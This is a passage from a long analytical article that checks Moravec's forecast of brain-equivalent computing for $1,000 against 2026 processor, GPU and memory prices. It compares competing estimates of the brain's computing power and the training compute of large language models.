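| Best-value GPUs, peak 32-bit speed | 2011–2017 | Launch price | 36 to 58 | 2056 to 2092 |
| 470 GPUs, peak 32-bit speed | 2006–2021 | Inflation adjustment not stated | 30 | 2045 |
| Nvidia datacenter GPUs, peak 32-bit speed | 2007–2025 | Launch price, dollars of the day | 31 | 2047 |
| Nvidia datacenter GPUs, peak 16-bit speed | 2007–2025 | Launch price, dollars of the day | 24 | 2037 |
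| AI chips sold, peak operations × bits | 2023–2025 | Estimated purchase price, 2025 dollars | 21 (17 to 28) | 2031 (2025 to 2042) |

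## What does a thousand dollars buy in the 2020s?

Moravec forecast that ordinary people would be able to buy machines that run at 100 million MIPS. In late 2026 a thousand dollars buys between a five-hundredth of that speed and slightly more than that speed, depending on how speed is measured. It buys at most about a thousandth of the memory he thought a brain needs.

US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so Moravec's thousand dollars are worth about $2,000 today. The figures below for what a thousand dollars buys are in the dollars of the day unless labelled otherwise. Doubling them gives roughly what a thousand 1997 dollars would buy.

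### Desktop processors

AMD's Ryzen 7 9700X, a desktop processor, went on sale in 2024 at $359. It has eight cores that run at up to 5.5 billion cycles a second. If all eight ran at that speed and finished four instructions per cycle, which is generous for most programs, the chip would do 176,000 MIPS. That is about 18 times the speed of the MacBook Moravec described in 2008, or about one doubling every four years.

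Reaching 100 million MIPS would take about 570 of these processors, which would cost more than $200,000, not including the rest of the computers. At the price of the chip alone, $1,000 buys 490,000 MIPS. If a complete computer with this processor costs $1,000, the same money buys 176,000 MIPS. Extending Coyle and Hampton's processor trend from the 1997 Gateway gives a similar figure, roughly 600,000 MIPS per thousand 1997 dollars by 2026.

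By the strict measure, the forecast is far from coming true. A computer that costs a thousand dollars is too slow by a factor of 100 to 300 if the price is in 1997 dollars, and by 200 to 600 if it is in today's. Counting the processor's peak arithmetic speed instead of its instructions doesn't close the gap, because eight cores reach less than three teraflops.

### Graphics cards

Consumer graphics cards come much closer. Nvidia's RTX 5080 has 10,752 arithmetic cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*. Each core does two floating-point operations per cycle at a rated 2.6 billion cycles a second, which gives the card 56 teraflops in 32-bit arithmetic. Its Tensor Cores reach about 225 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic.

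The table lists the manufacturers' rated peak speeds for the leading cards since 2022 and for two complete machines. Where two speeds are given, the first is 32-bit and the second 16-bit. Most of the late-2026 prices come from the YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed, as reported in GSMinfo's *Найкращі відеокарти листопада 2026 року* (2026).

| Product | Peak teraflops | Launch price | Late-2026 price | Teraflops per $1,000 at launch | Teraflops per $1,000 in late 2026 |
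|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (2022) | 83 / 330 | $1,599 | – | 52 / 206 | – |
| Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti (2025) | 44 / 176 | $749 | $1,440 | 59 / 235 | 31 / 122 |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 (2025) | 56 / 225 | $999 | $2,200 | 56 / 225 | 26 / 102 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (2025) | 105 / 419 | $1,999 | $6,500 | 52 / 210 | 16 / 64 |
| AMD RX 9070 XT (2025) | 49 / 97 | $599 | $980 | 81 / 162 | 50 / 99 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small AI desktop (2025) | 30 / 125 | $3,999 | – | 8 / 31 | – |
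| HP Omen 45L, a desktop with an RTX 5090 | 105 / 419 | – | $4,390 (summer) | – | 24 / 95 |

AMD's 16-bit figure leaves out the card's matrix circuits, so it is a minimum. Peak ratings from different makers are not always comparable, but game performance is a rough check on these two cards. Hardware Unboxed found the RTX 5080 about 16 percent faster than the RX 9070 XT at high resolution, and the RTX 5080's 32-bit rating is also about 16 percent higher.

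By the middle yardstick, the forecast came true in early 2025 but did not stay true. No card gave 100 teraflops of 32-bit speed per $1,000 before adjusting for inflation. In 1997 dollars, all four of the 2025 cards reached that level at their launch prices, and the RTX 4090 had come within about 5 percent of it in 2022. Some cards did sell at about their launch prices. TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026) reports that RX 9070 XT cards sold for $600 earlier in the year.

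Graphics card prices then rose 35 percent in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracked the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries. The RTX 5090 cost about $4,900 in the US around September, which TechSpot put at 145 percent above its launch price, and $6,500 by the end of November. TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026) listed one at $6,499.99 as a $100 discount.

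One reason is that Nvidia can sell the same silicon for more elsewhere. According to Hardware Unboxed, most of the chips that could go into an RTX 5090 now go into a professional card that costs about $16,000, or into AI products. The other reason is that AI datacenters are buying enormous quantities of memory, which every card needs.

In less than two years, Moravec's measure, here the 32-bit speed that $1,000 buys, fell by almost half for the RTX 5070 Ti and by more than two-thirds for the RTX 5090. At the 30-month doubling time that Epoch AI found for earlier GPUs, it would have risen by more than half. Sales helped only a little. Tom's Hardware's *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti* (2026) reported $1,199 as the lowest price seen for that card during the Black Friday sales, and at that price $1,000 still bought only 37 teraflops. In late 2026 the RX 9070 XT is the only card in the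 table that still roughly meets the middle yardstick in 1997 dollars. The RTX 5090 falls short by a factor of three.

### Whole machines

A graphics card needs a computer to run, and Moravec divided speed by the price of the whole machine. The best evidence on that measure comes from Windows Central (2026), which found the HP desktop on sale for $4,389.99, less than an RTX 5090 cost on its own. Per thousand 1997 dollars, the desktop delivers 48 teraflops in 32-bit arithmetic, about half of what the forecast required, and 191 in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly twice the requirement.

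Moravec's thousand dollars is equivalent to about $2,000 today, which could buy the parts for a home computer with 49 teraflops at 32 bits and at least 97 at 16 bits. An RX 9070 XT graphics card at $980 would leave about $1,000 for the processor, memory, disk and case. That budget is tight because memory is expensive in late 2026.

Small machines built for AI do worse, because more of their price goes to memory. Nvidia's DGX Spark reaches Moravec's speed on the loose yardstick, with 125 teraflops at 16 bits, but at $3,999 it costs about twice his price after adjusting for inflation. Nvidia advertises it at a petaflop, ten times Moravec's figure for the brain, but that rating is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that half of them are zeros. Removing the allowance for zeros halves the rating, and going from 4 bits to 16 divides it by four.

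By the loose yardstick, which counts 16-bit multiplications as equivalent to ordinary instructions, the forecast of "before 2030" has come true early. Consumer cards have passed 100 teraflops per $1,000 since at least 2022, even without adjusting for inflation, and most still do at late-2026 prices. The HP desktop falls about 5 percent short of that threshold in today's dollars but is well above it in 1997 dollars.

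### What datacenters pay

AI companies buy different chips, and on average they get somewhat less 16-bit speed for their money than most of the graphics cards in the table offer, even at the cards' late-2026 prices. Epoch AI estimated that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, which is the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. Dividing by 16 gives 87.5 teraflops of 16-bit speed for $1,000. At that rate, Moravec's target would cost $1,143.

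A thousand 1997 dollars buys about 175 teraflops. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, the average purchase passed 100 teraflops per thousand 1997 dollars in about the first quarter of 2025. Some chips did much better than the average. Google's TPU v6e, for example, gives 225 teraflops for $1,000 in today's money, at the price Google pays.

Buyers spent about $60 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's data in the last quarter of 2025. At $1,143 per brain-equivalent, that bought the computing power of over 50 million brains by Moravec's estimate.

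Nvidia's H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025 and does nearly 1,000 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so the smallest purchase is about ten brain-equivalents. That price leaves out the server to hold the chip, and the networking, building and power supply that a large installation needs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

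In 1997 dollars, the average would fall below Moravec's target only if these extras added 75 percent to the cost of the chips. In today's dollars, the average is already below the target, and extras that added 50 percent would cut it to 58 teraflops.

Electricity costs less than the equipment. Nvidia's B300 draws 1,100 watts and does roughly 2,300 teraflops at 16 bits, or about 49 watts for each brain-equivalent. Running one brain-equivalent continuously for a year uses about 430 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $43 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling.

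Epoch AI also warns that real programs can get much less than these peak speeds for the same money. The datacenter case is weaker still on the middle yardstick, where dividing by 32 instead of 16 gives 44 teraflops for $1,000. Even this figure is generous, because many of the chips are rated on lower-precision numbers.

Whether the datacenter price counts depends on what the machine is for. Companies can share an expensive chip among many customers or rent it out by the hour, so the price per operation matters more than the price of a chip for a service that runs in a datacenter. Moravec was mostly thinking about robots, which would carry their own computers, so a robot that used an H100 would need a whole one rather than a tenth of one.

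### One megabyte for each MIPS

Moravec's estimate covered memory as well as speed. By his rule of one megabyte for each MIPS, a cheap brain-equivalent machine would need 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes.

Moravec explained the rule in terms of time. Dividing a machine's memory by its speed gives roughly how long the machine takes to run through its whole memory once. At one megabyte per MIPS, that takes one second, which he called "a nice human interval".

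When Moravec published his list of machines, the newer ones no longer followed the rule of one megabyte of memory per MIPS. The 1997 Gateway had 64 megabytes for its 350 MIPS, or 0.18 megabytes per MIPS. The 1996 Power Tower 180e had 16 megabytes for 300 MIPS, about a twentieth of what the rule required. No machine on the list dated after 1990 had more than 0.4 megabytes per MIPS.

Moravec expected new models to have too little memory for their speed, and customers often added more later. But that explains only a temporary shortfall, and this one persisted in machines spanning seven years.

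GPUs depart from the rule far more. Counting one FLOP as one instruction, an RTX 5080 would need 56 terabytes of memory to match its 32-bit speed, but it has 16 gigabytes, about 1/3,500 of that. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes and the DGX Spark has 128, so a brain's worth of memory would take more than 3,000 RTX 5090s or nearly 800 DGX Sparks.

GPU memory keeps falling further behind speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size of the memory attached to Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as fast as 16-bit speed. At those rates, memory per unit of speed halves about every two and a half years. The B300, from 2025, has 288 gigabytes. If memory kept doubling at the same pace, a single GPU would hold 100 terabytes in about 2053, decades after GPUs passed Moravec's figure for speed.

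Moravec listed video processors among the exceptions to the rule, and a graphics card is a video processor that turned out to be useful for other things. It can do a great deal of arithmetic on a small amount of data by reusing the same numbers. The ratio of memory to speed was therefore typical of only one kind of computer, and a poor guide to how much memory would come with brain-equivalent speed.

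### The 2026 memory shortage

Memory became much more expensive just as processors were getting close to Moravec's speed. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the market research company TrendForce, estimated that the largest cloud companies would spend 47 percent of their capital budgets on memory in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. These figures cover both DRAM, the working memory that a processor reads and writes constantly, and NAND flash, the slower memory in storage drives.

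Manufacturers responded by moving production to the memory that AI servers use. Some of this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of DRAM chips stacked next to the GPU. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reported TrendForce's view that the shift leaves little capacity for GDDR7, the memory in the newest graphics cards, and that manufacturers are also withdrawing from the older GDDR6. Even PC makers who expected weaker sales kept buying memory because they feared tighter supplies in 2027.

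DRAM contract prices kept rising through the year, but more slowly. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) gave increases of about 80 percent in the second quarter, 40 percent in the third and 20 percent in the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gave TrendForce's fourth-quarter forecast as 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM. The figures may differ because they cover different products, since 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) gave 15 to 20 percent with HBM included. With any of these fourth-quarter figures, contract prices nearly tripled between March and December.

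TrendForce expects smaller increases in DRAM prices in every quarter of 2027. The ranges in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) add up to a further rise of between 8 and 31 percent by the end of 2027. Counterpoint, another research company, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

The shortage may reduce the memory on future GPUs. IT之家 reported that Nvidia was considering stacks of eight memory chips instead of twelve for its Rubin Ultra GPU. This would cut each GPU's memory by a third and let the same supply of memory chips go into 50 percent more GPUs, but it would move the hardware further from Moravec's ratio.

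### The price of 100 terabytes

A hundred terabytes of memory costs hundreds or thousands of times more than $1,000, whichever of several prices is used. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, to cost between $3 and $5.50 a gigabit in 2027. At those prices, 100 terabytes (800,000 gigabits) would cost between $2.4 million and $4.4 million, and $1,000 would buy 23 to 42 gigabytes.

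Memory on graphics cards has a similar price. Nvidia sells the RTX 5060 Ti with either 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory, and in late 2026 Hardware Unboxed put the two versions at about $500 and $810. Each extra gigabyte therefore cost about $39, and at that rate 100 terabytes would cost $3.9 million. When the cards came out in April 2025, the difference was only $50, or about $6 a gigabyte. Retailers may charge more for the extra memory than it costs them, but customers still have to pay that price.

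Ordinary desktop memory is cheaper. In mid-2025, 32 gigabytes cost roughly $100, so 100 terabytes would have cost about $300,000. If shop prices followed contract prices from March to December 2026, the cost is now at least $900,000, not counting any rise between mid-2025 and March 2026.

The most expensive way to buy the 100 terabytes of memory is as part of GPUs. That would take 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost $32.5 million at the 2025 price. Together they would run at about 1.2 exaflops at 16-bit precision, more than 12,000 times the speed Moravec thought a brain needs.

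Flash memory costs much less per byte, but it is too slow for Moravec's purpose. A fast drive reads around ten gigabytes a second. Fifty two-terabyte drives working at once would need over three minutes to read 100 terabytes, but by his rule the machine should take about one second.

### How much memory does the forecast need?

By Moravec's own figure, his memory forecast was too high by a factor of 900 or more in today's dollars and about 450 in 1997 dollars. The memory shortage isn't the main reason, because at mid-2025 prices $1,000 bought about 330 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which was already 300 times too little.

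But the figure of 100 terabytes is harder to defend than the figure for speed. Moravec based the speed on what an efficient program would need, but for memory he counted every synapse and gave each one a byte. That is closer to copying a brain cell by cell, which he had rejected for speed. (Someone who did want to copy it would need more than a byte. At the 24 bytes for each excitatory synapse in the K computer's simulation, the total would be 2,400 terabytes.)

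Applying the retina method to memory gives a far smaller number. A program that detects edges and motion in a million-point image has to hold the current image and the previous one, which take up about two megabytes at one byte per point. Multiplying by the same 100,000 gives 200 gigabytes for the whole brain. At about $9 a gigabyte, that much ordinary memory would cost $1,800, or about $900 in 1997 dollars, which is within Moravec's budget if the money doesn't have to buy anything else. The same amount on graphics cards would cost $7,800.

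Two hundred gigabytes is probably too low, because the retina needs to hold information only for a moment, while the rest of the brain stores what a person learns over a lifetime. The requirement could be anywhere from 200 gigabytes to 100 terabytes, a 500-fold range. That range is wider than the uncertainty about speed in any of Moravec's own estimates, and it means a thousand dollars' worth of memory in 2026 could be nearly enough or far too little.

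## How far do the dates move if the brain needs more computing?

On the loosest of the three yardsticks, $1,143 bought Moravec's 100 million MIPS in late 2025, at the average price of AI chips. If a brain does 10^17 operations a second, as one of his contemporaries thought possible, the same money buys a thousandth of a brain. In 1998 this disagreement seemed almost harmless, because forecasters expected computers to improve tenfold every three to five years. Progress has since been slower, so an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power now moves the date much further.

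### The objections of 1998

Moravec estimated how much computing power a program needs to match the retina and scaled the result up to the whole brain by volume. In the exchange that Hanson opened, Anders Sandberg doubted both steps. He argued that the retina is highly optimised and repeats the same arrangement of cells, so it may not resemble the rest of the brain. It also has to be a thin sheet, which puts its cells farther apart. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, seems to be a dense three-dimensional network that could do much more computing in the same volume. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical but thought this could make his estimate either too high or too low.

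Sandberg also preferred counting neurons to measuring volume. His numbers lower Moravec's figure to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, although he thought counting neurons would raise it. This moves the forecast date about three to seven years earlier if computing per dollar doubles annually.

Paul Hughes, another commentator, thought that microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, might take part in the brain's computing and raise Moravec's figure at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from the performance of the whole retina, so his 1,000 MIPS already covered whatever happened inside its cells, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, rejected the microtubule idea, arguing that microtubules occur in all complex cells and so don't explain why minds depend on brains.

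Moravec's reply answers any objection about hidden machinery, but only if the retina does nothing more than detect edges and motion. Later research gives some reason to think it does more. Neurons in the mouse retina, for example, work together to register the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same place whatever its speed. A program that only detected motion would not reproduce this.

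### Counting signals between neurons

Sandberg's other estimate started from the cortex, whose 30 billion cells form columns of about 100 neurons. He rounded the number of columns to 10^8. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction to handle, the total is 10^16 instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

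The rounding matters because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. Thirty billion cells make 300 million columns, and without the rounding the total is nine times as high, close to 10^17. Moravec rejected the whole approach because he cared only about the final computation.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a similar count for the whole brain. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations a second. He treated this as close to an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal above the noise, and a computer would not need that repetition. He took Moravec's retina-based 10^14 as his lower figure. He saw no reason to think the retina was more wasteful than the cortex, since evolution has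 probably optimised simple functions like edge detection more thoroughly than abstract thought.

Bostrom also noted that the lower figure, 10^14, is enough only if programmers know how to replace groups of a thousand neurons with efficient code. They might learn how to do that only by studying a complete working brain simulation, in which case the first human-level machine would need far more computing. This is a good reason not to use Moravec's figure to set the date, at least for anyone who plans to copy the brain's design.

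In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 computations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 computations a second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that a $1,000 personal computer would match the brain by around 2020. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) quotes him as expecting 10^16 calculations a second for $1,000, half his earlier figure, still by around 2020.

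### How the hardware dates turned out

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 teraops, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months. At that rate, the fastest supercomputers would reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for machines of the same speed.

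Bostrom was right about both dates. BlueGene/L passed 10^14 in 2005, as he noted in a postscript that year. Roadrunner reached a petaflop in 2008 and Frontier an exaflop in 2022, and steady growth between them would have passed 10^17 in about 2017. Bostrom had warned that the industry's growth trend had little predictive power beyond about 2012, so his later forecast was more accurate than he had reason to expect.

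Larger budgets helped Bostrom's forecast. In another postscript, from 2000, he argued that the useful measure was how much computing a fixed sum such as $100 million would buy. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, but its budget, which included technology development, was about $1 billion. At that price, $100 million bought 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than half of Bostrom's upper figure. AI chips then closed the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the average purchase in early 2023 provided 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations a second per dollar. At that rate, 10^17 16-bit operations a second cost less than $3 million.

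Kurzweil's date was much too early. In 2020, Nvidia's V100, a datacenter GPU, did about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000, so $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s. That was 2,000 times less than his original brain figure and 1,000 times less than his revised one. Adjusting for inflation since 1999 would narrow either gap by less than a factor of two. At the end of 2025, the average AI chip sold still provided about 230 times less computing per $1,000 than his original figure.

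The cause was the rate he assumed. The computing that a thousand dollars buys had to double every ten months from the 1997 Gateway to reach 2 × 10^16 by 2020. Even in the fastest decade in Nordhaus's data, 1985 to 1995, it doubled only every 11 months. At the recent rate reported by Epoch AI, a thousand dollars will buy 2 × 10^16 in about 2039.

### Carlsmith's range

The most thorough of these estimates is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

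- **Mechanistic:** estimate the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's working parts in enough detail to do the same tasks. This gave him a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17.
- **Functional:** find a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scale up, as Moravec did.
- **Limit:** use the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling.
- **Communication:** use the rate at which the brain moves information around. Carlsmith discussed this only briefly and had not checked the numbers.

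The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which implies that a brain running on about 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, no more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s can be necessary. Carlsmith did not think this argument airtight, but some of the experts he consulted were quite confident in it.

He gave the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one, partly because he shared Sandberg's doubt about the retina and partly because nobody knows exactly how many FLOP/s it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Estimates based on some recent neural-network models of retinal neurons were higher than his main range, but he considered them weak evidence.

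Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. These estimates are for what would be enough with the right software, and a more efficient program might need less. He also assumed that memory and communication would keep up with the arithmetic, though in GPUs they often don't. He warned that his choice of experts may have favoured lower figures.

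Moravec's 10^14 is near the lower end of the mechanistic range. The rival estimates are higher largely because they assume high firing rates. Carlsmith's report uses about 10^14 signals crossing synapses each second, or roughly one per synapse, while Bostrom assumed 100 per synapse and Kurzweil 200. At one signal a second, Kurzweil's estimate falls from 2 × 10^16 to 10^14, the same as Moravec's, and Bostrom's falls to 2.5 × 10^15. Sandberg's estimate is harder to correct, because a column of 100 neurons could send 100 signals a second even if each neuron fired only once a second.

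Even with a lower firing rate, the total is uncertain because the computing needed for each signal is also uncertain. A synapse changes strength as the brain learns, and several of Carlsmith's experts thought 1 to 100 FLOP per signal was a reasonable range for modelling this. For 10^14 signals, 10 FLOP each gives a total of 10^15, and 100 FLOP each gives 10^16. One expert thought the brain might also learn by adjusting ion channels, which are far more numerous than synapses, and that would raise the total further.

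Other complications matter less. Glial cells, which support neurons and may process some information, are about as numerous as neurons but use much less energy. Carlsmith estimated that including them would probably raise the total by less than a factor of two. He judged that direct electrical connections between neurons would not add much either.

Simulating the brain's cells in detail takes far more computing. In 2005 the Blue Brain project planned to simulate a column of 10,000 realistic neurons in real time on a 22.8-teraflop machine. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s for a whole brain, which corresponds to a million columns, or 10 billion neurons. With the 100 billion neurons he had used in the original paper, the total would be ten times higher.

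Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that a simpler simulation of firing neurons would need 10^18 calculations per second. According to Grace, the roadmap forecast that a $1 million project could afford this by 2019 if supercomputer trends continued, or by 2042 on the trend for ordinary computers. 2019 has passed, but the chips alone still cost about $11 million at late-2025 prices. This doesn't count directly against Moravec, because he was not trying to imitate cells.

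### What a factor of ten costs

If the brain needs ten times as much computing as a forecaster thought, the date moves later by 3.3 times the doubling time, because a tenfold increase in speed takes 3.3 doublings. The table compares what forecasters assumed with what researchers have measured since.

| Source of the rate | Doubling time (years) | Delay for each factor of ten (years) |
|---|---|---|
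| Kurzweil, 2000 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 1 to 1.5 | 3.3 to 5 |
| Grace, 2015 | 1.2 | 4 |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.3) | 5.6 (4.7 to 7.6) |
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 2.5 | 8 |
| Processors, 2015–2022 | 5.9 | 20 |

The early forecasters knew that their brain figures might be wrong but argued that it hardly mattered. Bostrom wrote that raising his upper estimate tenfold would "merely add three to five years". In the discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil believed. Kurzweil replied that a thousandfold error would delay the date by 9 years, a millionfold error by 17 and a billionfold error by 26. At a doubling every 1.7 years, the same errors would delay it by 17, 34 and 51 years.

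The next table shows when $1,000 in 2025 money would buy enough computing to match each estimate for the brain. It starts from the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, which gave 87.5 teraflops at 16-bit precision per $1,000. The 2.2-year column uses a rate near the slow end of Epoch AI's interval, but still faster than the 32-bit rate for earlier GPUs.

| Brain figure (operations a second) | Who used it | Price at the end of 2025 | $1,000 date, doubling every year | Every 1.7 years | Every 2.2 years |
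|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | *Mind Children*; bottom of Carlsmith's range | $114 | Before 2023 | Before 2023 | Before 2023 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | $1,143 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, "more likely than not" enough | $11,400 | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 10^16 | Sandberg's signal count; Kurzweil, 2005 | $114,000 | 2032 | 2037 | 2041 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom's upper figure; top of Carlsmith's range | $1.14 million | 2036 | 2043 | 2048 |

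Changing the yardstick moves these dates much less than changing the brain figure does. Counting 32-bit speed halves the computing the money buys, which adds one doubling, or about two years. Using 1997 dollars roughly doubles the budget and takes about two years off. Moving down one row, to a higher brain figure, adds more than three doublings. The exception is the strict yardstick, on which processors improve so slowly that each extra factor of ten adds twenty years.

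The future dates also assume that prices keep falling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives the rate as 49 percent a year. But graphics cards became more expensive during 2026, and each year without progress would delay all the later dates by a year. For 10^14, a small change in price determines whether the date has already passed.

### Why the error matters more now

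In 1998, the estimate of the brain's computing power made little difference to the outlook. With yearly doubling from the Gateway, a thousand dollars would buy 10^14 operations a second in 2017 and 10^17 in about 2027, roughly two and three decades away. At the recent rate, the corresponding dates are 2026 and 2043. The estimate now determines whether cheap brain-equivalent hardware is already here or still nearly two decades away.

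Slower progress also gives buyers more reason to pay for speed early. Moravec told one commentator in 1998 that he was happy to wait for faster machines, given their exponential improvement "compared to the merely linear increases bought by money". At that time, spending ten times as much saved 3.3 years of waiting. It now saves 5.6 years at Epoch AI's rate, and about seven if doubling takes 2.2 years.

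Grace thought Moravec's $1,000 threshold was far too strict, because a computer that lasted three years and replaced a worker paid $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million. The computer would have to work around the clock to be worth that much, since 40 hours a week for three years comes to only about $310,000. At late-2025 prices, $310,000 bought 2.7 × 10^16 operations a second and $1 million bought 8.75 × 10^16, which is nearly the top of Carlsmith's range. These prices leave out servers and electricity.

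## How much computing do large language models use to train and run?

In 2025 the company xAI spent about $500 million to train one model, Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That is 500 times what Grace thought a computer that replaced a worker might be worth. Grok 4 is a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Moravec's figure for the brain is a speed, so it can be compared directly with the speed of inference. Comparing it with training compute takes one more step, because training compute is a total amount of computing.

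### Turning a total into a time

A person takes roughly 30 years, or about 950 million seconds, to grow up and learn a profession. In that time, a computer running at Moravec's brain-equivalent speed of 10^14 instructions a second would execute about 10^23 instructions. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, a model that took 10^23 FLOP to train used the same amount of computing.

Moravec's view that learning shapes most of the brain's detail is a reason to compare training with a person's experience. He argued that genes cannot specify every connection, because humans have 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genome. But a baby also inherits the results of evolution, which he estimated took up to 10^18 survival experiments, whereas a language model starts from random numbers. The division therefore compares only amounts of computing, not how well a brain or a model uses it.

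### How researchers estimate the total

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their largest models, so Epoch AI estimates it in one of three ways.

The most direct way to estimate a model's computing is to count its arithmetic. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two FLOP. Training also works backwards through the model to find how to change each parameter, which takes about four more FLOP per parameter, for a total of about six. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, or about three times the computing in one of the 30-year spans.

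If the developer's hardware is known, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed the chips probably reached. It used this method to estimate that training GPT-4 (2023) took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 210 spans.

When neither kind of information is available, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It takes models whose training compute it knows, fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, and finds where the new model's scores fall on those curves. To test this method, it held out models with known training compute and estimated their compute from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, which produce long chains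 of working before they answer, because their scores depend partly on computing they use after training.

For 30 years of computing at brain speed, the table uses 10^23 operations at Moravec's estimate, 10^24 at the speed Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough, and 10^26 at Bostrom's upper figure.

| Model | Training FLOP | Epoch AI's confidence | 30-year spans at 10^14 a second | At 10^15 | At 10^17 |
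|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.15 × 10^23 | – | 3 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision | 210 | 21 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | 640 | 64 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 1,500 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Grok-3, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | 4,600 | 460 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | – | 5,000 | 500 | 5 |

By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, training Grok 4 would have taken one brain-equivalent computer about 160,000 years. By Bostrom's upper estimate, it would have taken about 160 years, and training GPT-4 nearly seven. The training estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or so, far less than the thousandfold difference between the two brain estimates.

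Epoch AI still lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, but it has little data on closed models released since early 2025. A company could have finished a larger run without outsiders knowing its size.

The models trained with the most computing are not always the best. GPT-5 (2025) probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found a more efficient way to improve it. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training, which then teaches it to do tasks well. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new post-training techniques for reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training computing.

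These totals also cover only the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, much of it on experiments. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

### The clusters

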